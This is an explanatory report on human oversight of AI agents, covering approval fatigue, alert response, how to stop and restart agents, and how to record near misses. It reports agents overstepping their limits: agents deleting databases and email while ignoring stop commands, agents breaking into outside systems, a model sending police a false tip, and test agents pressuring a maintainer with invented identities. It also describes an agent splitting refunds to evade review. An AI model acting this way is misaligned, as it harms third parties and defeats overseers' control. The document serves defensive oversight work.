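*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable outside result. The researchers gave a coding agent 682 tasks that could easily go wrong. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of them with no approval step and in 14.8% with Anthropic's check, a reduction of only a quarter. The comparison isn't a clean test of the product, because the researchers ran the check with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's and used different software to run the agent in the two conditions. Still, it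 suggests that blocking 89% of obvious dangers may prevent a much smaller share of the harm in harder work.

Another reasonable objection is that the testers had nothing to lose, whereas someone whose own database is at risk will probably read more carefully. Laboratory research on searching for rare targets partly supports this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds that rewards also help, but that rarity has the stronger effect when the rarer targets carry the larger rewards. People working on their own code would therefore probably block more than 13.6%, but how much more is unknown.

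Anthropic's data from real work avoids this objection but has other weaknesses. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Also, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, a mode's percentage would fall if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions, even if the agent did just as much damage.

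Despite its testers' poor results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer reviewing one important change to a system they know is in a different position from a tester on their 50th prompt. The study measured habitual approval under test conditions, so it can't establish how well that engineer would do.

Some customers already divide screening between the automatic check and people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses the check for most work but verifies each call by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. These are success stories on Anthropic's own site, so they show where experienced users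 still want control, but not how many mistakes those users catch.

### Frequent alarms and rare targets

Hospitals have long had problems with machines that raise too many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

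Trained nurses examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, 93% concerned episodes too short to need treatment. A deployer can likewise overrate its alerts by counting every accurate one as a success, even when nobody needs to act on it.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms without measuring how staff responded, so their figures show the burden on nurses but not its effect on patients. They do describe one death, which became public in 2010. The patient's monitor warned several times of a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest, but none of the staff on duty recalled hearing the warnings, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Responding to alarms also takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue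 on the Work of Nurses*.

Rarity also makes people miss things, even when no alarms are sounding. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report a target.

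Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added images showed cancer, but they were so spread out that cancer appeared in only about 1% of everything the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

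Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected them. Apart from how rare cancers were, the sessions also differed in that the later one took place in a laboratory and affected no patients. If anything, that should have made the radiologists less careful.

The retailer's harmful actions are rarer still, at 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The closest evidence comes from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, whereas the retailer's 0.1% covers all kinds of harm together, so any single kind, such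 as a refund to a stolen card, would be rarer.

Reading a payment request isn't the same as searching a picture, so these percentages won't transfer exactly. But the pattern fits the permission study, in which testers saw dozens of harmless prompts and one dangerous one. Some of the decline over a session may therefore have come from testers learning that prompts are harmless, in which case a rest would not fully reverse it.

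*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that failed to remove the effect in earlier experiments: making people wait before answering, showing them half of the picture at a time, and using eye tracking to point out areas they had not looked at. Having a second person search the same pictures helped in some experiments but not in others. A deployer should therefore be sceptical of an approval button that stays grey for five seconds, and shouldn't assume that a second signature will catch what the first person missed. Adding known targets did help, but mainly in finding targets that resembled them, which matters for the design of seeded tests.

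### Designing requests that people can judge

The most direct way to counter the prevalence effect is to send people fewer harmless requests. If an automatic check with the rates published for the two-stage system screened the retailer's actions first, about one in six of the actions it flagged would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all actions. The reviewer would see about 48 requests a day and would have good reason to read each one. The check would still miss one or two harmful actions every day, so the retailer would also need its fixed rules for large refunds.

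Another way is to combine many small requests into one larger decision. Suppose the retailer recalls a $40 lamp that 400 customers bought (invented figures). The agent could ask for approval 400 times, or it could present one plan to refund all 400 orders, for a total of $16,000. A manager is much more likely to check that plan against the recall notice than to read the 300th request.

A careless approval also costs more when the decision is larger. Automatic checks often treat approval for one thing as approval for another, so the plan should state exactly which orders it covers, the maximum amount for each and when the approval expires. Ordinary code can then compare each refund with those limits and send only the exceptions to a person.

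Reviewers also need better information, because a command's wording may not show what it will do. For example, a routine command to clean up a project might also delete the source code. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, records its effects and shows them to a second AI model before deciding whether to keep the changes. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command but lacked the harmful code the command would run.

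| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Showing the reviewing model the predicted effects of an action reduced harm a great deal, but the model still blocked most of the harmless twins. Showing it the observed effects reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold cannot do. Judging by the last row, a short request with the right facts can also be better than a long one. This is only one benchmark, and the reviewer was a model, but people would probably find the effects at least as useful.

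The method suits commands that software can undo. The retailer can't make a payment as an experiment, but it can calculate what the payment would do. A good request would show the reviewer that the customer paid $240, that the agent has proposed refunding $240 to a different card, that the courier has no record of a return, and that this would be the third refund to that card this month. An order number, an amount and two buttons would be too little. The figures should come from the payment processor and the courier, because the agent's own summary may contain the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch.

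Anthropic hides an agent's reasoning from its automatic check because the reasoning can be persuasive even when it is wrong. It may persuade human reviewers too, so AWS's advice to show them the reasoning needs some care. It seems sensible to put the records first and the agent's explanation below them.

Finally, a deployer can limit how many requests each reviewer receives. The permission study gives no safe number, since performance was already poor early in the session. The retailer should set the limit by comparing how many known mistakes its own reviewers catch at the start of a shift with how many they catch after 20, 50 and 100 requests. Once a reviewer reaches the limit, further requests should go to a colleague or wait. If the software approves them automatically instead, the queue will be shorter but harmful actions will get through.

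## What happens after an alert: handover, stopping and restarting

A reviewer who recognises a harmful action still has to stop it in time. Software must route the alert to somebody, who then has to acknowledge it, understand what is going on, decide what to do, carry out the decision and confirm that it worked. For a fraud alert at the retailer, the steps might take this long (invented figures):

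| Step | What happens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Software sends the alert to the fraud analyst on duty | 10 seconds |
| Acknowledgement | The analyst notices the alert and takes it on | 2 minutes |
| Understanding | The analyst reads the orders, the payments and the agent's recent actions | 3 minutes |
| Decision | The analyst decides to stop all refunds | 30 seconds |
| Execution | Software withdraws the agent's access to payments | 20 seconds |
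| Confirmation | The analyst checks the payment ledger for further refunds | 1 minute |

The response takes seven minutes, and the agent can still make payments during the first six. At 10,000 actions a day, it acts about every 8.6 seconds, so it performs roughly 42 more actions in those six minutes before the stop takes effect.

Seven minutes would be quick by the standards of ordinary software failures. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton, which makes the game PUBG, cut its average time to detect an incident from 8.8 minutes in 2024 to 1.6 minutes in the first part of 2026, and its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Snowflake's *Troubleshoot Incidents Faster by Giving Your AI SRE Unified Telemetry* (2026) gives a customer baseline for complex incidents of 10 minutes to detect, 120 to investigate and 15 to fix. Snowflake sells tools that speed up investigation,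 so it has a reason to stress that step, but understanding the problem also takes longest in the retailer's example.

These procedures start only if there is an alert. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that it went undetected for 72 days.

### Holding the action first

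Whether the six minutes are short enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. If the agent changes the address on an order that ships tomorrow, the analyst has hours to correct it, so the agent can go ahead while someone checks. A card payment goes out in seconds. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, too quickly for any on-call engineer to stop it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop gave the same warning about agent failures in general.

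In the earlier example, a thief asks for 30 refunds of $190. If they all go to one card, the third would take the total past the $500 limit and set off an alert. If the alert only notifies the analyst, and the agent issues a refund every 8.6 seconds, the other 27 go out in under four minutes and the retailer loses all $5,700. With the same trigger and the same analyst, the retailer loses $380 if software holds the third refund and everything after it.

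If an action could do its harm before a person can stop it, the software should hold the action and a person should review it afterwards. The retailer should judge this by its slow response times, such as those on a Sunday evening, because an average of six minutes can include some responses that take twenty. It can also slow the harm down by sending the agent's refunds in a batch every half hour. An alert will then often arrive in time to remove a refund from the batch, and customers will hardly notice the delay, because card refunds already take days to appear. A refund added just before the batch is sent is not protected unless the software makes every refund wait a minimum time.

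### Who can stop the agent, and what if nobody answers

An analyst responding to an alert needs more information than a reviewer approving a single refund. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists the action, its likely impact, the agent's reasoning and the execution history. It makes sense for an alert to also show what the software has already put on hold, what is still running, how much money could leave in the next ten minutes, and which controls the analyst can use. An alert that reads only "Suspicious refund activity, score 0.91" would leave the analyst to look all of that up while the agent keeps running.

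Anyone on shift should be able to pause the agent without asking permission. If the analyst must first find a manager, and that takes five minutes, the agent takes about 35 more actions. A needless ten-minute pause delays about 70 actions, nearly all of which can wait. For refunds, the balance clearly favours stopping, but it would be different for an agent that controls something people depend on from minute to minute. A junior reviewer who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will look for the manager anyway, so the retailer has to accept false alarms without reprimanding anyone.

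Software needs the same authority. NIST's October 2026 *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* calls for automatic shutdown of the affected trajectories and a pause for similar agents, according to the National Law Review. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail or are tampered with.

Reversing the damage requires more authority than stopping it. Restoring yesterday's customer records would also erase today's correct edits, so a manager should decide whether to restore them once the agent has stopped.

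If nobody answers a request to approve a large refund, the retailer's rule already passes it to the duty manager and keeps the refund on hold, much as AWS advises. But stopping partway through a task isn't always safe. An agent that has deleted a customer's old address but not yet saved the new one should finish updating the record before it pauses, or the next parcel will have no delivery address. The retailer needs to choose the default for each type of action beforehand. It should also record who decided what, when and why, as AWS recommends.

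### Whether an AI agent should respond first

An AI agent can acknowledge an alert within a second, even at three in the morning. Boris Tane, a software developer whose company is built on the idea, argues that agents can now do most on-call work, which means responding to alerts day and night. Agents would investigate, fix what they can, and wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered.

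ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’* reports that PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, has introduced an agent named Paige and expects agents and people to manage incidents together. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Komodor's co-founder estimates that the company's agent can resolve about 30% of cases alone. Many of these are routine, such as restarting a crashed program.

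*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) presents Tane's case and then disagrees with it. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about those an agent tries to fix and can't. People would then join late, face several failed repairs as well as the original problem, and might have to work against an agent that keeps trying. There is some precedent for a repair that does more damage than the fault. Huang reports that an AI coding tool at Amazon chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

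Published accuracy figures support some caution. *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, in Business News This Week, reports November 2026 test results from ResolveAI, which sells an agent that is the first to respond to alerts. On 49 difficult live incidents, a single investigation by the company's new model passed 38.8% of the time. Combining five investigations matched the strongest general model ResolveAI tested. Accuracy should be higher on ordinary alerts, but an agent that acted on every diagnosis in that test would have treated the wrong problem more often than not.

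Krafton still has people respond to incidents because, according to its engineer Junghun Kim, AI can misjudge an incident and take an action that is hard to roll back. AI helps with debugging and writes up what happened. The company reached its 10-minute repair time with this arrangement, but it credits the response system it built over nine years rather than the AI.

The disagreement is mostly about repairs. Investigation takes up much of the response and does no damage if the agent can only read data, so there is a good case for letting an AI agent start it at once. The agent could also be allowed to pause refunds, since a person can undo a pause. Repairs to customer records should wait for the analyst, who should be alerted at the same time as the agent, not after its third failed attempt.

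An alert about another AI agent needs extra care because the responder may read the same text that misled that agent. The American guidance says to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. It also recommends having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family.

### What happened when people took over at Alibaba

Hochstein's prediction is about engineers who join late, but there is evidence from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer service workers supervised an AI agent in some of their chats, while another 345 handled every chat themselves. The workers often had three chats open at once. Those supervising the agent could take over from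 it at any time, and a monitoring algorithm passed chats to them when it detected trouble.

The study covers 680,676 chats, but only 39,432 were standard enough for the agent, and it handled 11,069 of those. Alibaba developed the system in May 2024, so it is more than two years old and much weaker than current agents.

Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in how often they returned within a week about the same issue. In the chats that suited the agent, duration fell by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise could be chance, although it was statistically significant when the researchers repeated the analysis hour by hour.

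Workers with an agent did slightly better on the chats it could not handle, finishing them about 2% faster and receiving ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because they switched to other chats less often.

Wang and colleagues then matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
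| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm detected a technical limit, worker took over | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected an upset customer, worker took over | 954 | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

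(The study estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. It gives 41% for the upset customers and 65% for the chats without a takeover. The figures here are converted exactly.)

When the agent reached a technical limit, human workers rescued the chat, though this took some extra time. They did much worse once a customer was upset. Those takeovers came later in the chat, and the workers then sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with about 10 in the other two groups) and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as beyond saving and put in less effort.

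Timing may explain less than the table suggests. Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the type of takeover. Matching can't fully correct for this, because only one of the two groups consists of chats in which the customer had already become angry. Angry customers would probably have given low ratings however well the worker did. Workers may also have stepped in unprompted where they saw a good chance of success. Only a minority of customers left ratings, and the figure for upset customers is based on just 446 rated chats. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the overall effects, but weaker evidence that a particular chat would have gone better with an earlier takeover.

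Still, earlier takeovers are worth trying. The retailer could have its monitor alert a person when a customer repeats a question, rather than waiting for the customer to get angry. The retailer should also review chats that nobody escalated. At Alibaba, customers in these chats gave ratings nearly as low as those of the upset customers, yet came back no more often than usual. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's manner, since the underlying issues seem to have been resolved about as often as usual.

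Alibaba could also have given the supervision to specialists, an arrangement the experiment didn't test. Wang and colleagues expect that specialists would notice frustration sooner, but would spend their days with annoyed customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work.

### Why a stop command may not stop the agent

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose email agent lost its instruction to wait for approval, also had trouble stopping it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room (a step called compaction) and lost the instruction.

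Willison reproduces the messages a Meta AI safety researcher sent to her OpenClaw agent in February 2026. At 6:00 pm she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands to delete email. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

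OpenClaw had a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was built into the software. Her own wording was probably not a recognised stop phrase, in which case the software would have passed it to the model as ordinary conversation. In a release just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added the phrases "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began to accept stop phrases that end in punctuation.

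All three of her phrases are now on the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ*, but each stops the agent only when it is the whole message. By default, anything else a user types during a run reaches the model at its next step and may change what the agent does without ending the run. Requiring an exact match is useful because a refund agent that stopped at the word "stop" would halt whenever a customer wrote "please stop sending me catalogues". A stop button outside the conversation avoids both problems, and it should work from a phone.

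A command that ends an agent's run can leave other work running. OpenClaw's background processes need a separate command, and the *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to run it, which may not work if the agent is ignoring them. Sub-agents, which are started by the main agent, can continue on their own, and so can queued tasks. OpenClaw's "/stop" command stops both and replies with the number of sub-agents it stopped, according to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*.

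An agent's credentials can keep working after the agent is shut down. If the refund agent has started a program on another server, shutting down the agent's own server leaves that program with a working key to the payment system. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this problem for agents that use many connected services. They wanted containment based on what an agent has permission to do, as well as on where it runs. In the TechRadar essay, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the October guidance for leaving identities and access tokens out of the layers it tells organisations to monitor, although deployed agents act through them. The guidance does tell organisations to revoke the credentials an agent has used.

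The retailer should therefore stop its agent from the outside in:

1. Withdraw the agent's access at the payment processor and the customer database, which works whatever is still running.
2. End the agent's processes, its sub-agents and its scheduled tasks, and empty its queue after saving a copy for the investigation.
3. Cancel any payments that the processor has accepted but not yet sent.
4. Watch the processor's ledger for new refunds under the agent's name. The agent's own statement that it has stopped doesn't count.

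Withdrawing access is much easier if each agent has its own credentials. If the refund agent shares a key with the website's checkout, revoking that key also stops sales, so the analyst may hesitate to do it.

### Conditions for restarting

After Yue stopped her agent, it apologised and wrote itself a permanent rule to get approval before any bulk operation. The rule sits in a file that survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose it. But it is still an instruction to the same model, and no software enforces it.

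The October guidance asks for much more before an agent runs again:

- **Rebuilt systems.** Restore the model, the surrounding software and the tool settings from versions known to be good, and fix whatever weakness the agent exploited.
- **Working controls.** Check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all function.
- **A replay.** Run the incident again to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it.
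- **A recorded decision.** Write down why the agent is restarting and what risk remains. Senior leadership has to be satisfied with that risk.

The guidance is voluntary and isn't aimed mainly at deployers, so they have to adapt it. A retailer that rents its model can't rebuild it, but can go back to an earlier version if the supplier still offers one, restore the agent's instructions and issue new credentials. The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking from its definition of a control incident. That distinction hardly matters to the retailer here, because an agent that a customer has talked into paying $5,700 needs the same checks before the retailer restarts it.

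The replay is the most useful of the conditions and the easiest to get wrong. The workshop's participants noted that an AI system may behave differently under similar circumstances, so if the retailer gives the agent the same messages again, the agent may behave correctly without testing the new controls. It is better to feed the recorded tool calls from the incident into the new controls, using dummy accounts, and see which call they block. The retailer should then vary the details, since a rule that catches 30 refunds of $190 might miss 60 of $95. It should also run a normal day's refunds through the controls, because a rule that blocks everything would pass the replay too.

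The retailer will face pressure to skip all this, because each hour the agent is down leaves about 417 actions undone. If staff need five minutes for each (an invented figure), that is about 35 hours of work. The retailer can reduce the pressure by restarting in stages. The agent could go back to answering questions first, then issue refunds below $20 under a low daily limit, and recover its full permissions after a week without trouble.

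The conditions for restarting should also match the scale of the intervention. A reviewer who pauses the agent over a refund that turns out to be correct should be able to restart it at once and note the reason. If every pause meant a rebuild and a meeting with senior management, reviewers would soon stop pausing the agent.

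## Finding and recording near misses

Each time somebody stops a bad refund, the retailer gets a chance to fix whatever caused it. But staff first have to recognise the event as a near miss, and the most prominent official definition leaves out many events that matter to a retailer.

That definition comes from the October 2026 guidance by NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, which covers "SI" agents. SI stands for "super intelligence". An executive order directs US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

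An SI control incident happens when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An SI control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

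Under these definitions, an agent can cause a control incident without harming anyone. Other definitions require harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The two approaches often disagree:

| Event | Judged by control | Judged by harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's automatic check blocks Claude from deleting training jobs | Near miss | Near miss |
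| The refund agent pays $40 to the wrong customer, and a colleague reverses it within a minute | Probably neither | Near miss |
| The agent splits a $900 refund into five of $180 to avoid review, and the customer was owed the money | Incident | Neither |
| A thief talks the agent into paying 30 refunds | Neither, because an attacker directed it | Incident |
| Agents in a British test target real people, and investigators find no harm | Incident | Near miss |

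The wrong refund is probably neither under the American definitions, because the agent was doing its assigned task, though badly, and $40 is hardly significant. But mistakes like this make up most of the retailer's 10 harmful actions a day. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a separate part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm, which could later cover these mistakes.

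In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

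AISI had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so the limit the agents broke was implicit. The American definition covers implicit limits, which makes this a control incident even though AISI found no resulting harm. Calling it a near miss would understate how far the agents got. AISI notes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

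### When the cause is unknown

Excluding attacks is reasonable because organisations already have procedures for them, and the new term picks out cases where the agent itself departed from its assignment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, from control incidents, which originate in the AI system.

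The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. I think the more practical objection is that a deployer often can't tell at first whether an attacker was involved. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary network and device monitoring may not capture prompt injection. A deployer can also miss at first that a security incident came from a model's own misaligned behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI at first viewed the break-in mainly as a security issue. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company later concluded its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

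So the retailer should record the event first and fill in the cause when it knows more. For its own records, it can combine the two approaches by defining an incident as any event in which the agent causes harm or gets past a limit, whoever prompted it. A near miss is then any event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Under these definitions, both the reversed refund and the thief's refunds belong in the log.

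### Where near misses turn up

**Blocked actions** are the easiest to collect because software records them automatically. At the published rates for Anthropic's two-stage check, about eight of the retailer's 48 daily blocks would be real near misses, so somebody has to separate those from the false alarms. The records don't include the harmful actions that the check allowed.

**Refused approvals** add a person's judgement, but a reviewer may refuse a refund because of a typing error, suspected fraud or a preference for store credit. The retailer can't tell these apart unless the reviewer gives a reason. A short list of reasons beside the refusal button would be enough to record it. This source misses everything that reviewers approve without thinking.

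**Reversals** include cancelled payments, restored records and requests for customers to return money. They are valuable because they reveal actions that got past every earlier control. However, they depend on somebody noticing the error, and customers are more likely to report a $40 underpayment than a $40 overpayment.

**Random log review** doesn't depend on anyone already suspecting a problem, but it is slow when harm is rare. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and two harmful ones get past every control. A person who reads 100 random actions a day, which takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, will find a harmful one about once every 50 days. Reviewers should also sample whole trajectories, since each step of an account theft may look harmless on its own.

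Software can search far more of the log. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a monitor that assigns a severity level to each of OpenAI's internal coding sessions within 30 minutes of the session ending. It reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from the company's recent internal evaluations for models that had escaped their test environments. The search found no escapes in evaluations run with Anthropic's own isolation tools, but it did find faulty settings that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. A search like this can find near misses that set off no alarm at the time, though it may overlook kinds of behaviour it was not designed to detect.

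**Staff reports** can reveal problems that the agent's log doesn't show. A warehouse worker might notice that three returned parcels came from customers whose addresses the agent changed last week. But staff see only a small part of the agent's work, and they will stop reporting if they get blamed or never hear back. In September, OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

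**Reports from outsiders** can reveal problems that everyone in the organisation missed, but outsiders often don't know that an agent was involved. They also need somewhere to send a report, and the October guidance recommends a channel for affected third parties. Someone has to read what they send. When OpenAI emailed the Australian agency that runs Medicare about a breach, the message went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check.

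### How late organisations found out in 2026

Several organisations found serious agent behaviour only long after it had happened:

| Event | When it happened | When the organisation found it | What led to the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's test agents target outsiders | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | A general security alert |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Mid-July | 20 July, about a week later | An investigation and contact with Hugging Face |
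| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About 11 August, 54 days later | A review of past runs |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September, 72 days later | An internal review |
| Claude reaches the internet during cyber evaluations | From April | 23 July, about three months after the earliest cases | A review of transcripts |

The false tip came from an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in a police form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 9 October report, in which the company says the instructions forbade logging in, creating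 accounts and entering personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The police's own filter marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage but also meant that no detective contacted Anthropic about it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

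OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June but the run continued. OpenAI intervened after an internal service failed on 4 July, then resumed its evaluations three days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the discovery to 20 July and the public disclosure to the next day. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In this case, better detection alone would not have been enough, because a monitor had already flagged the activity.

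OpenAI then began searching its old logs. Information Age describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which found the June breach in Australia. An agent researching medical spending had retrieved non-public files from the statistics portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company notified the government on 10 September, about a month after finding the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. By the time The Standard published *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data.

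Anthropic began its own review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It later extended the search, and The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

AISI was much faster, but partly by luck. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. An agent that attracted less attention might have continued for longer. AISI is now building real-time monitoring for evaluations.

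All five events happened in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will misbehave. They are better evidence that even companies with large security teams can hold records of an event for months without knowing it. Typical delays may be longer than those in the table, which can't include events that nobody has found yet.

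### What to write down

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that public reports leave out much of what an investigator needs, such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. They recommend activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They also sort causes into three groups: the system itself, the context it was working in, and the agent's cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

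Here is a record for the refund agent on those lines. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event and times | Refund to the wrong customer. Approved at 14:05, noticed at 14:20, cancelled at 14:22 |
| How it came to light | A support worker was following the chat |
| Task | Refund Maria Lopez $180 for a coat she returned |
| What the agent did | Searched by name, opened the first match and refunded another Maria Lopez, who had bought the same coat |
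| What it should have done | Used the order number in the customer's message |
| What stopped it | The customer happened to mention the last digits of her card. No rule or monitor reacted |
| Harm found | None beyond a 17-minute delay |
| Harm that could have followed | $180 paid to a stranger, perhaps for good |
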